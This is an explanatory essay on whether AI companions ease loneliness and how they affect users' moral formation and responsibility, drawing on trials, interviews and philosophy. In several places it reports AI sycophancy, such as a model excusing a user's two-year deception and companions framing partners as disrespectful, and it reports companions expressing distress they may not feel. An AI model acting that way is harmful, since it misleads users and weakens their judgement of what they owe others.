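In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,394 completed the four weeks, and the analysis covers 981. The others had mostly missed surveys or daily tasks.

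The first version of the report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), linked voice chatbots to less loneliness than text chatbots, at least at moderate levels of use, and personal topics to slightly more loneliness. The updated version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), no longer supports these claims. It reports that neither the type of chatbot nor the topic significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

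The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. But participants chose how long to talk, with average daily use ranging from 1 to 28 minutes, so this result doesn't come from the random assignment. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. According to the first report, both might be due to holidays or the season.

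A later analysis of the same trial did find an effect of topic, but on a different outcome. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked at whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. The survey asked about AI and humans separately, so people could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
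|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Overall, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people talked about, so simply getting used to ChatGPT doesn't explain it.

The groups' preferences for AI already differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot were more likely to drop out if they had to do it every day. But Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preferences, and the difference grew over time, whereas a chance difference would tend to shrink. The result is probably real, but it concerns what people said they would do, so we don't know whether anyone confided less in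 their friends.

Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which 944 people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other. People rated the AI's support above the stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Another language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had wanted to talk to an AI.

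Trials that assign people to a chatbot may underestimate how much comfort chatbots give to people who seek them out. Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Committed users can be far more attached. In research that De Freitas's review describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to anyone they were asked about.

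### Which comes first, the companion or the loneliness?

If a survey finds that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier, that alone doesn't show why. Suppose Tom is lonely and uses his companion heavily. He may have turned to it because his friends drifted away. Talking to it may have kept him at home on evenings when he might have seen them. Or depression may have led him both to avoid people and to stay up talking to a chatbot. Similarly, people who take a lot of painkillers have more headaches, mostly because headaches make people take painkillers, although taking them too often can also cause headaches.

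The link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial may partly reflect reverse causation, with loneliness leading people to use the chatbot more. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for loneliness that began during the trial, for example because someone's friends stopped calling in the second week.

A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness once they adjusted for other factors, such as neuroticism and social network size. That weighs against a simple link between more use and more loneliness. But if companions caused people's social networks to shrink, adjusting for network size would hide some of the harm.

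A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions several times, can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys and 466 answered three. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially, which could mean regular conversation or companionship but also advice on life decisions.

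In one study, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. But the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

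The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and Folk warned against describing the result as a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could affect both loneliness and chatbot use. The surveys asked about events such as moving house and breaking up, but a slowly worsening depression would be harder to detect. If chatbots do increase isolation, that is compatible with the short experiments, since Tom could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier by the summer because he had gone out less.

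### Character.AI and Replika users over a year

*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, comes closer to real companionship than most of the trials do. Its 63% drop-out rate is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers couldn't contact the roughly 60% of the original 1,182 users who had left the recruitment website. Around nine in ten of the rest replied. Those who returned had been less happy at the start, and had used the chatbots less intensively, than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only for differences they had measured or could model.

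How much people used the companions at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the companions heavily at the end had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Through this continued use, each additional standard deviation of use at the start was estimated to lower well-being by only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

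The researchers suggest that companions displace human contact. But the same survey measured people's final well-being, their current chatbot use and, for the first time, how long they spent with other people, so it can't show which changed first. The same pattern would appear if people became unhappy, saw fewer people and then turned to a chatbot. The study did account for earlier well-being, which makes it less likely that the link simply reflects people who were unhappy from the beginning.

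*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) used Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then matched these people with similar Reddit users who posted about other chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or not about AI at all.

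Yuan and colleagues compared changes in Replika users with changes in similar people. If signs of loneliness rose by five points among Replika users and by two among the others, the estimated effect of Replika would be three points. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of trends that affect everyone. They found that Replika users came to write more about relationships and express more grief, but also to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

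These increases can be attributed to Replika only if the groups would have changed in the same way had nobody used it. The researchers' own interviews give reason to doubt that. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many of the 18 users they interviewed had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If someone installs Replika after a bereavement, their posts will probably become sadder even if the app helps. Users may also have started using the app well before their first forum post. In addition, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in early 2023, near the start of the study period. De Freitas's review cites evidence that this made users' posts sadder, so some of the distress may have come from losing a companion rather than from having one.

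An experiment that takes AI away avoids some of these problems. The title of the two-week experiment described earlier, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reports benefits, but its participants mostly gave up uses of AI other than companionship.

### From comfort to judgement

We can't infer from loneliness and well-being scores whether a companion has improved or damaged someone's judgement. Tom might feel heard because his companion helped him see what he owed his friend, or because it agreed with him that she was being unfair. His loneliness score could fall by the same amount in both cases. A null result for well-being doesn't rule out harm to his judgement either, since he could become more self-righteous without becoming less happy.

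In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants shifted towards AI for personal matters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction after three weeks of sycophantic AI. Both findings add some indirect support to the worry that friends will have fewer chances to correct a user, though this would matter less for someone who had nobody to ask.

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. People who discussed emotional matters relied on it more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points over the month. Yet they rated their conversations as less helpful. Nobody checked whether the advice was good, so the extra reliance could have led to better or worse decisions.

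The same trial directly measured beliefs about AI consciousness. After a month, people who had used a warm chatbot were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used a cold one. Warmth made no detectable difference among people who had only one conversation. Most participants remained sceptical, and philosophers disagree about what would count as good evidence. But the warm and cold chatbots were the same model, with one pattern in its activity turned up or down. If that adjustment changes what people believe about AI in general, they are responding more to the chatbot's manner than to evidence, which is poor epistemic judgement whether or not any AI is conscious.

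## How does comfort differ from moral formation?

Comfort changes how a person feels after a conversation, while moral formation changes how they tend to judge and act over many years. AI companions can provide comfort. But the main philosophical accounts hold that people form their character by dealing with others whom they can hurt, who object when they do, and who may or may not forgive them, so a companion can't fully take the place of those people. Whether using one also makes anyone's character worse is an empirical question, and the trials of chatbots and companions did not measure it. The evidence so far consists of philosophical arguments, psychological research on human relationships and interviews with eleven users.

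### Practice and correction

Aristotle thought that people can learn facts from a teacher, but that they become honest or brave by acting that way until it is a habit, as Yoldas explains in *The Normative Side of Building Friendship with AI Companions* (2023). For example, Tom becomes reliable by turning up when he would rather sleep. He could become good at making excuses in the same way, since repetition forms bad habits as easily as good ones.

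Practice needs correction, because people don't notice all their own mistakes. Aristotle ends his discussion of friendship in *The Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that good friends "correct each other's deficiencies", while bad people "confirm each other in things that are not good". The remark about bad people nearly describes social sycophancy. Friends also influence each other by example, because each grows more like what he admires in the other. An AI companion can point out a fault, but it can less easily set an example. Tom might admire a friend who crossed the city in the rain to see him in a play, but he has less reason to admire his companion for being available at two in the morning, because that takes no effort.

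Aristotle was describing the best kind of friendship, between good people who care about each other for their own sake. He thought it was rare and slow to develop, and that many friendships rest on usefulness or pleasure instead. Yoldas argues that an AI companion can't offer the best kind because its goodwill is only simulated. That may be right, but many of Tom's human friends would also fall short of Aristotle's standard.

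In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares moral skills to the craft skills that workers lost when machines took over their tasks. Moral skills include noticing that a friend is hurt, or knowing whether an apology would help or make things worse. Vallor warns that people may lose these skills or never acquire them if technology removes the occasions for using them, but doesn't think this is inevitable, since technology can also give people more practice. Skill alone isn't enough for good character, because a swindler may also be very good at noticing what other people feel.

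Whether moral skills decay in this way, and how quickly, is an empirical question, and the answer would depend on what the companion does for the user. If Tom takes every quarrel to his companion but still has to talk to his friends afterwards, he gets less practice in deciding what he thinks but about as much as before in apologising. If the companion reassures him so much that he never raises the quarrel with his friends, he loses practice in both.

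### Answering to someone

Other people also shape Tom by holding him responsible. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described "reactive attitudes", our natural responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. We also have these attitudes towards ourselves, such as guilt and remorse when we fail to treat others as we think we should.

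Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a person to manage or treat and don't hold them responsible. de Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, quotes his remark about a person seen only in this way: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We take this attitude towards someone experiencing psychosis, for example, but it is the exception between adults.

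Although Strawson was writing about free will rather than moral education, his account explains why a friend's anger can be a form of respect. By resenting Tom's absence, she treats him as someone who could have come and should have. If his companion tells him that he was exhausted and couldn't help it, the companion is excusing him. That is fine when the excuse is true, because people who hold each other responsible also accept excuses. It would be a problem if the companion found an excuse every time, in his tiredness, stress or childhood. It would then be explaining his conduct much as a doctor explains symptoms, and he might start to see himself that way.

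As de Ruiter notes, forgiving differs from excusing because the person who forgives still believes that the other did wrong. On most accounts, only the person who was wronged can forgive. The companion can tell Tom that he is forgiven, but the person he wronged is his friend, whose exhibition it was. If the companion persuades him that he did nothing wrong, he will see no reason to ask his friend for forgiveness.

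### Four replies to Tom

The difference between comfort and formation is easier to see in particular replies. Suppose Tom's companion answers his story about the missed opening with "You'd had an awful week, and anyone might have fallen asleep." This may well be true, and he feels less ashamed. He has also had some practice putting a painful experience into words, which many people find hard. But the reply doesn't mention his friend, so it gives him no practice thinking about her.

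The companion might give a verdict instead: "You were in the wrong, and you should apologise." If Tom follows this advice, he gets practice in apologising. He gets little in working out when he owes an apology, much as a student who copies a correct answer gets little practice in algebra. (Whether people should take moral conclusions on trust at all is a separate question about responsibility.)

A model can clear a user of blame in language that sounds like analysis, which makes the verdict hard to recognise. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Someone who reads many such replies may get better at making their own conduct sound good.

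The companion would demand more of Tom if it asked, "What do you think the evening was like for her?" To answer, he would have to imagine his friend greeting people while she watched the door. This would give him practice in seeing what he owes her, which is half of moral judgement as defined here. However, nobody would check his answer. If he decided that she was probably too busy to notice, the companion could question him further, but it would know only what he had told it about her evening.

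Suppose his friend rings him and says, "I kept looking at the door. You were the only person I'd asked to come early." Tom has learned something he couldn't have worked out by reflection. He has to listen without defending himself, decide how much of the reproach is fair, apologise without knowing whether she will accept, and turn up next time. Responding to her gives him practice in acting on his judgement as well as forming it.

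It also carries risks that the other replies don't. She may exaggerate, he may lose his temper, and the friendship may end. People can have many such conversations and learn only to avoid them.

A companion could say the same words if Tom asked it to play his friend. Rehearsing his apology that way might help him, but it couldn't repair anything between him and his friend. He could also use both kinds of reply by calming down with the companion's help, thinking about its question and then ringing her. A companion that leads him to make that call contributes to his moral formation, even though the most important part happens when he talks to her.

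### A partner with nothing at stake

The strongest argument that companions can't form character is that their users can't wrong them. Tom's companion has no stake in the relationship, so it loses nothing if he lies to it or forgets it for a month, and it doesn't ask him to repair anything. He can therefore spend a year with it without ever having to make amends, which is one of the main things a person of good character must be able to do.

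Smith and colleagues support part of this argument with research on human couples. Over time, partners have to take account of each other's goals and needs, which can change how they behave in lasting ways. Giving something up for a partner can also make people feel better and improve the relationship, but an AI companion gives its users no real chance to do this.

The argument combines several kinds of claim, and evidence bears on only some of them.

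| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People form good character largely by dealing with others whom they can wrong and who object | Empirical, once we agree on what good character is |
| Nobody can wrong a companion | Philosophical |
| A companion has no stake in the relationship | Mostly philosophical |
| A companion asks for no repair | Empirical, and may vary by product |
| Time with a companion replaces dealings with people | Empirical |

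Without the claim in the last row, the argument shows at most that a companion isn't enough to form someone's character. The same is true of many harmless things, such as Tom's toaster. To conclude that companions weaken character, we also need evidence that they displace the people who would have formed it, or that they teach bad habits directly. The evidence for displacement is mixed. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral one, but they valued its advice more highly relative to that of friends and family.

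Whether anyone can wrong a companion depends on whether anything can go well or badly for it. If it has no experiences, insulting it does no more harm to it than insulting a diary would do to the diary. Most people probably believe that current chatbots have no experiences, but surveys of users can't show whether they're right, and some future systems might have experiences.

The claim about repair is already partly false. One of de Ruiter's interviewees said that her companion sometimes "sounds distressed and hurt", and that this affected her physically. When another companion discussed what would happen if its user, Tim, could no longer pay for his subscription, it told him that it would always think about him even if they lost contact. Software can express needs and ask for an apology. But when it expresses needs it doesn't have, it might train people to respond to whoever sounds most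 hurt rather than teach them what they owe others.

The reasoning also has a gap, because people learn from many relationships in which they owe the other party little or nothing. Tom's therapist has no stake in the exhibition, and a character in a novel can't resent him, yet either might help him see that he let his friend down. The argument shows that Tom can't answer to a companion for missing the exhibition, but it doesn't rule out that a companion could help him answer to his friend.

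### In defence of friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a more psychological version of this argument in the *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which accompanied the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Social friction means pushback, criticism and misunderstanding. Perry told Scientific American that it doesn't make us feel good, "but we learn from it". According to The Star's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* (2026), Perry argues that people deepen their relationships and develop moral understanding through such friction, because they are never perfectly attuned to one another, and that an AI that always agrees deprives them of this chance to learn.

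Perry's argument is about feedback and doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has feelings. Researchers could therefore test it, and a chatbot that objected at the right moments could in principle supply some of the friction. But the experiments Perry was discussing don't show that friction teaches people anything. People who were more willing to apologise after hearing criticism had not necessarily become better at judging when to apologise.

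People can also learn the wrong lesson from friction. After his friend's two-word reply, Tom might resolve to be more careful with promises, or he might decide that she is difficult and stop making any. *Intellectual Humility*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes attempts that were meant to make people humbler about their beliefs but seemed to make them more defensive. More recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes may help if they can also affirm that it is all right to be wrong. So criticism may work best when it comes with some reassurance.

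The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) holds that AI can imitate empathy but can't feel it, and that relationships with other people are part of how a person becomes who they are meant to be. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

The idea that people are meant to become something is theological, and no trial could test it. It also leads to a different objection from Perry's. If friction matters because it teaches, a chatbot that taught the same lessons would be an adequate substitute. But if relationships with people are part of a good life in themselves, someone who had only an AI companion would be missing something even if their judgement were excellent.

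### Does feeling understood help people admit fault?

Comfort may sometimes make correction possible. Admitting a fault is frightening for someone who already suspects they are worthless, and easier for someone who feels secure. If so, a companion that makes Tom feel accepted might help him admit he was wrong.

In 2018, Harry Reis and three colleagues ran three experiments and a diary study to test a related idea, that people inflate themselves less when they feel that those close to them understand and value them. Reis describes the studies in Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*. In some cases, the researchers asked one group to write about a time when someone close had been responsive, and another to write about someone who had been unresponsive. In others, they asked one group to list two kind things their partner had done in the past week, which is easy,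 and another to list ten, which is so hard that people start to wonder whether their partner is kind at all.

In all three experiments, people who had been led to feel understood inflated themselves less. College students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits, such as "faithful" and "imaginative". Adults rated their share of the responsibility for 26 household jobs, such as cooking and paying bills. In the last experiment, people saw the correct answers to 13 trivia questions and then said what they would have answered without seeing them, which measured how much they claimed to have known all along.

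The household measure is the closest to Tom's problem, because someone who overestimates their share of the washing-up is probably being unfair to the people they live with. But none of the experiments measured whether people admitted to having wronged anyone. They also compared people who felt understood with people who felt neglected, and feeling understood may only remove a need to boast that neglect creates. If Tom already feels reasonably well understood, the results don't show that feeling more understood would make him humbler.

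In the diary study, college students reported on each day for two weeks. On days when they felt better understood, they said they were more open to opinions that differed from their own. This suggests that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, but a good day could make students both feel better understood and be more open.

Other research on human relationships supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence of cause. *Conversations for Change* (Thorson, Beck and colleagues, 2023) reports a 937-person study of four weekly guided conversations with a new partner. Warmth towards the partner was associated with gains in intellectual humility. *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility* (Davis, Lemay and colleagues, 2025), based on research with 498 people, found that the same person may be much readier to admit being wrong in one relationship than in another.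 Respect, care and a feeling of safety were associated with greater readiness.

All these studies involved human partners, and a chatbot's understanding may not have the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out that language models don't care whether a user is suffering, yet people often rate their replies as more empathic than those of humans. A reply can feel understanding without showing that anyone values the user. If humility comes from believing that someone values us, it matters whether Tom thinks his companion values him. He may feel understood while knowing that the companion would have been just as kind to anyone. The three-week trial's null result for intellectual humility is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

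If security does help people face criticism, the best reply to Tom would combine comfort with criticism. The companion might acknowledge that he had a terrible week, add that one missed evening doesn't make him a bad friend, and then ask how he plans to make it up to her. A sycophantic companion would reassure him without asking that question.

### When the alternative is worse

The argument for friction is most convincing for people who have decent friends. People whose partner mocks them whenever they admit a mistake, or whose parent brings it up for years, mostly learn to hide their mistakes. For them, talking to an AI companion may be the only chance to say "that was my fault" and see what it is like. Whether this makes it easier to say to a person is an empirical question. Aristotle's account supports part of this objection, because he thought the company of bad people makes a person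 worse.

Others have nobody else to talk to. If Tom had just moved to a new city and knew no one, then without his companion he would spend the evening alone with his own version of events. Yet Perry counts socially isolated people, along with the young, among those most at risk from agreeable AI, because it could reinforce their distorted views. People without friends have the most to gain from a companion's comfort, but if it misleads them, they have nobody else to correct them.

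Human friends also flatter. If Tom rings a friend who has never liked the artist, he may hear that the artist has always been self-centred. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an agreeable reply affected people just as much when they thought a human had written it. A fair test would therefore compare an average AI companion with an average friend, loyalties and grudges included, and the main experiments didn't do that.

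A flattering friend may still do less damage over time than a flattering AI companion. A friend can see how Tom behaves and may hear the other side of the story from someone else. Tom may also let that friend down one day, and the friend is then likely to find his excuses less convincing. A companion that receives only Tom's account has no such evidence to change its responses. This difference is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured how much it matters.

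### Could a companion be a real friend?

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that machines can be friends. He considers what Aristotle's best kind of friendship requires, including mutual goodwill, honesty, rough equality and a variety of shared activities. We infer a human friend's goodwill from what the friend says and does over the years, because we never observe it directly. Danaher argues that if a robot behaved the same way just as consistently, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.

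One objection is that we know how a chatbot was trained as well as how it behaves. Developers trained it partly on ratings of what people like to hear, so its kind words are weaker evidence of goodwill than a friend's. If Tom discovered that someone had been paying his sister to be nice to him, he would rightly reconsider her kindness, even if her behaviour had been perfect. Danaher doesn't think a robot's origins should count against it as long as it consistently behaves as a friend would. This disagreement is about what friendship is, so more data on chatbots can't resolve it.

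Today's companions fall short of even Danaher's behavioural standard in many ways. They can't help Tom move house, and many agree with him too readily. Danaher's argument concerns what machines could become. He also defends the more modest claim that robots can be useful or pleasant friends, and can complement human friendships. Someone could accept this claim and still believe that companions can't form a person's character.

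Danaher's argument is more helpful for some parts of moral formation, such as correction, than for others, such as accountability. A companion could reliably correct Tom's faults without caring about him, just as a spellchecker corrects his spelling, so if he mainly needs correction, only its behaviour matters. But if he also needs to answer to someone he has hurt, the companion's good behaviour isn't enough, because he must actually have hurt the companion.

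### Guilt towards a companion

Some users do feel accountable to their companions. Between June and October 2025, de Ruiter interviewed six Replika users and five ChatGPT users twice each, three to eight weeks apart. All eleven considered their AI companion an important part of their lives. Eight were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and four of them were married to a human. The names used here are de Ruiter's pseudonyms.

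John often falls asleep early, and feels guilty that he has no time left to tell his companion about the end of his day. Lisa, a student who regards ChatGPT as a friend, feels guilty when she orders it to summarise an article. Her free account limits how many messages she can send, so she doesn't use one to say thank you, and that bothers her too. "I won't do that to my friends," she said. Chloe coaxed her companion into an erotic conversation despite warnings from the app. The next day she felt she had exploited it, and told it, "I'm so sorry for pushing your boundaries."

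These accounts show that such feelings exist, but not how common they are. Most participants came from online groups for people attached to their companions, and de Ruiter asked them directly whether they ever felt guilty. The feelings were also unstable. Lisa reminded herself that ChatGPT probably wouldn't feel bad, Adele told her companion, "You're here to make me happy," and Georgia excused her companion's untruths because of how it was made.

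One reason to count this guilt as moral practice comes from virtue ethics, the tradition that began with Aristotle. Some philosophers in this tradition hold that the way we treat humanlike machines both reflects and affects our character. Lisa applies the same standards to her chatbot as to her friends. If politeness is a habit, thanking a chatbot could strengthen it and make someone more likely to thank other people. De Ruiter's interviews were not designed to test this empirical prediction.

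On the other hand, guilt is useful mainly because it alerts people to harm they have done, and here there is probably none. Lisa is probably right when she tells herself that ChatGPT won't mind, though she would be making an excuse if she said the same about a person she had ordered around. So she may be practising feeling guilty when she has hurt nobody, or talking herself out of guilt, and neither is obviously good preparation for the next time she hurts a friend.

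To her credit, Chloe took the question of consent seriously. Later, she and her companion developed a poetic language that avoided the app's warnings, which strengthened her feeling that the companion was actively taking part. But a chatbot that tends to go along with its user can't provide much independent evidence that it is willing. A human partner could have told her that she had misread the situation, and she would have had reason to believe them.

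Patience with a companion may not carry over to people either. Sabrina noticed that when her companion forgets something, she puts it down to the way OpenAI built it, but she doesn't forgive her husband when he forgets. De Ruiter points out that Sabrina is excusing the companion, because she doesn't think it has done anything wrong. Her husband can pay attention and sometimes doesn't, so she holds him responsible. Noticing the contrast might make her more patient with him, but it might also make him seem worse, especially since she likes having "everything on my terms" with the companion.

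## Do users still take responsibility for their judgements?

Many people ask an AI for a moral verdict, and some act on it, but little research shows whether they still take responsibility for the result. In experiments, an AI's moral advice persuades people about as well without reasons as with good ones. In real conversations, some users let a chatbot judge their partners, and some send messages it wrote for them, though severe cases are rare. Records of these conversations seldom show what users believed or did afterwards.

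### What it takes to own a judgement

Suppose Tom concludes that he wronged his friend by missing her exhibition. He takes responsibility for that judgement if he can say why he believes it, would give it up if his reasons failed, and accepts what follows from acting on it. If his sister asks why he should apologise, he can say that he promised to come and that his friend was counting on him. If he learns that his friend rescheduled the opening and forgot to tell him, he changes his mind. And if he apologises and it goes badly, he accepts that apologising was his own decision.

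People get many of their moral views from parents, friends and books, and Tom could get this one from his companion and then make it his own. But if the only reason he can give his sister is that the companion said so, he can't tell whether the judgement would still hold if he had been ill rather than tired.

A person can also be responsible for a judgement without deserving all the blame for it. If Tom's companion gave him terrible advice, the company behind it may share the blame, but Tom still chose to follow the advice.

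### Accepting a moral verdict on trust

People take most facts on trust. Nobody thinks less of them for believing what physicists say about exotic states of matter without checking. Philosophers disagree about whether people may also take someone else's word that they treated a friend badly.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes a woman who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that it is, and she believes it. Hills accepts that the woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining the reason in your own words and reaching the right conclusion in similar cases. If Tom takes it on trust that he should apologise for missing the exhibition, he may not see that he also owes an apology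 for forgetting his brother's birthday dinner.

People often need only the right answer to a factual question. Someone can catch a train, for example, without understanding the timetable. Hills thinks morality requires more, because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons. Hills doesn't object to people asking for advice, as long as they use it to help them think.

Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) examines cases where someone already knows the relevant facts and defers only on the moral question. It is normal to ask an expert whether fish feel pain, but it seems odd to ask whether their pain matters and believe the answer just because the expert gave it. Yet if there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, it is hard to see why this should be odd. McGrath has explored the possible explanation that moral advisers are hard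 to check. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have to compare a moral adviser's verdicts with our own moral judgement, which is what we were unsure of. This is a particular problem with an agreeable companion, since a user may consider it a good judge of quarrels because it keeps agreeing with them.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deference on the grounds that our mistakes would hurt other people. Suppose Tom has noticed that he blames the other person in almost every quarrel and regrets it within a week, while his sister usually judges correctly from the start. If he relies on his own judgement in order to grow wiser, his friends suffer for his mistakes. On Enoch's view, he should defer to his sister, even though something is lost when he acts without understanding.

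That seems right for urgent decisions, and it is compatible with much of what Hills says. Tom can apologise tonight because his sister told him to, and work out later why he should. But Enoch's argument supports deferring only to an adviser who is more reliable than oneself, and it is unclear whether an AI companion is more reliable than its user.

There is some evidence that AI advice can be good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, and asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to rate the columnist's advice and GPT-4's. The usefulness ratings did not differ significantly, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. But advice that people find useful may still be wrong, and the raters had only their own moral judgement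 to go on, which is the problem McGrath raises.

Users who defer to a companion may also adopt a principle without noticing. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) points out that chatbots rarely make their ethical assumptions explicit, and cites evidence that recent ChatGPT models tend towards utilitarian answers, which judge actions by their overall consequences. A companion might tell Tom that he would have been miserable company, so it was better for everyone that he stayed at home. That verdict ignores his promise, and he might reject it if he saw that it depended on treating promises as unimportant.

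### When does a belief become offloaded?

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) try to define exactly when someone has handed a belief over to an AI. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Suppose Tom asks his companion to help him write to his girlfriend, Anna, about cancelling dinner twice. So far he has only handed over the drafting, much as people save phone numbers instead of memorising them. But the companion adds that Anna's behaviour shows a lack of respect for him. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading.

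1. Dependence. Tom comes to believe that Anna doesn't respect him at least partly because the companion suggested it or framed the story that way. He may still feel that he reached this view by himself.

2. Commitment or action. He reasons or acts as if it were true. For example, he starts an argument with Anna instead of asking why she cancelled.

3. Sustained conformity. The belief lasts and shapes how he sees later events. When Anna arrives late a month afterwards, he takes it as further proof.

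The belief may then spread to others connected with it, so that Tom also decides that Anna's friends look down on him.

The paper is inconsistent about whether all three conditions are necessary. Its formal definition requires all of them, but a later passage allows that the first two may be enough, with the third marking the point where the belief becomes stable. Under the formal definition, researchers couldn't identify belief offloading from a single conversation, because one conversation can't show that a belief lasted.

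Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person hands over the research but keeps the decision. Tom would be delegating if he asked for common reasons why people cancel dinner, then rang Anna to find out which one applied. Delegation can turn into offloading without his noticing, as when he asked only for help with wording but also received an opinion of his girlfriend.

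The conditions could also describe much ordinary human influence. If Tom's sister had told him that Anna doesn't respect him, he might have believed it, acted on it and kept believing it. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a person passes on a belief they already hold, whereas an AI generates one that the user wouldn't have reached independently. But Tom's sister might also form her opinion while he is talking. A clearer difference is that she has to answer for what she said. Tom can ask her next month why she said it, and she may have to see Anna at Christmas.

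Someone can meet all three conditions and still take responsibility for their judgement. Suppose the companion asks whether Anna cancels on other people, and Tom realises that she never does. He concludes that she doesn't take their plans seriously. The belief came about through the companion, guides what he does and persists, but he can give his reasons for it and would drop it if Anna explained herself. If he could keep believing it only by going back to the companion for reassurance, that would be much closer to a failure of responsibility. Guingrich and colleagues count both cases as offloading. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it can't show how often either happens.

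### Do people weigh the reasons?

If people took responsibility for a moral view they got from an AI, we would expect good reasons to persuade them more than a verdict alone. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

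In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed ChatGPT had written it, and others believed a philosopher had. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced both groups equally.

The second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether they would discount advice from a source they had seen fail. Participants first asked a chatbot about other problems, and got either sensible advice or absurd advice, such as a suggestion that one person whose teammates weren't doing their share try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then got advice on the dilemma, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. When that advice was selfish, it moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever chatbot they had used. Those who had seen the absurd answers trusted the chatbot less, but this didn't reduce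 its influence.

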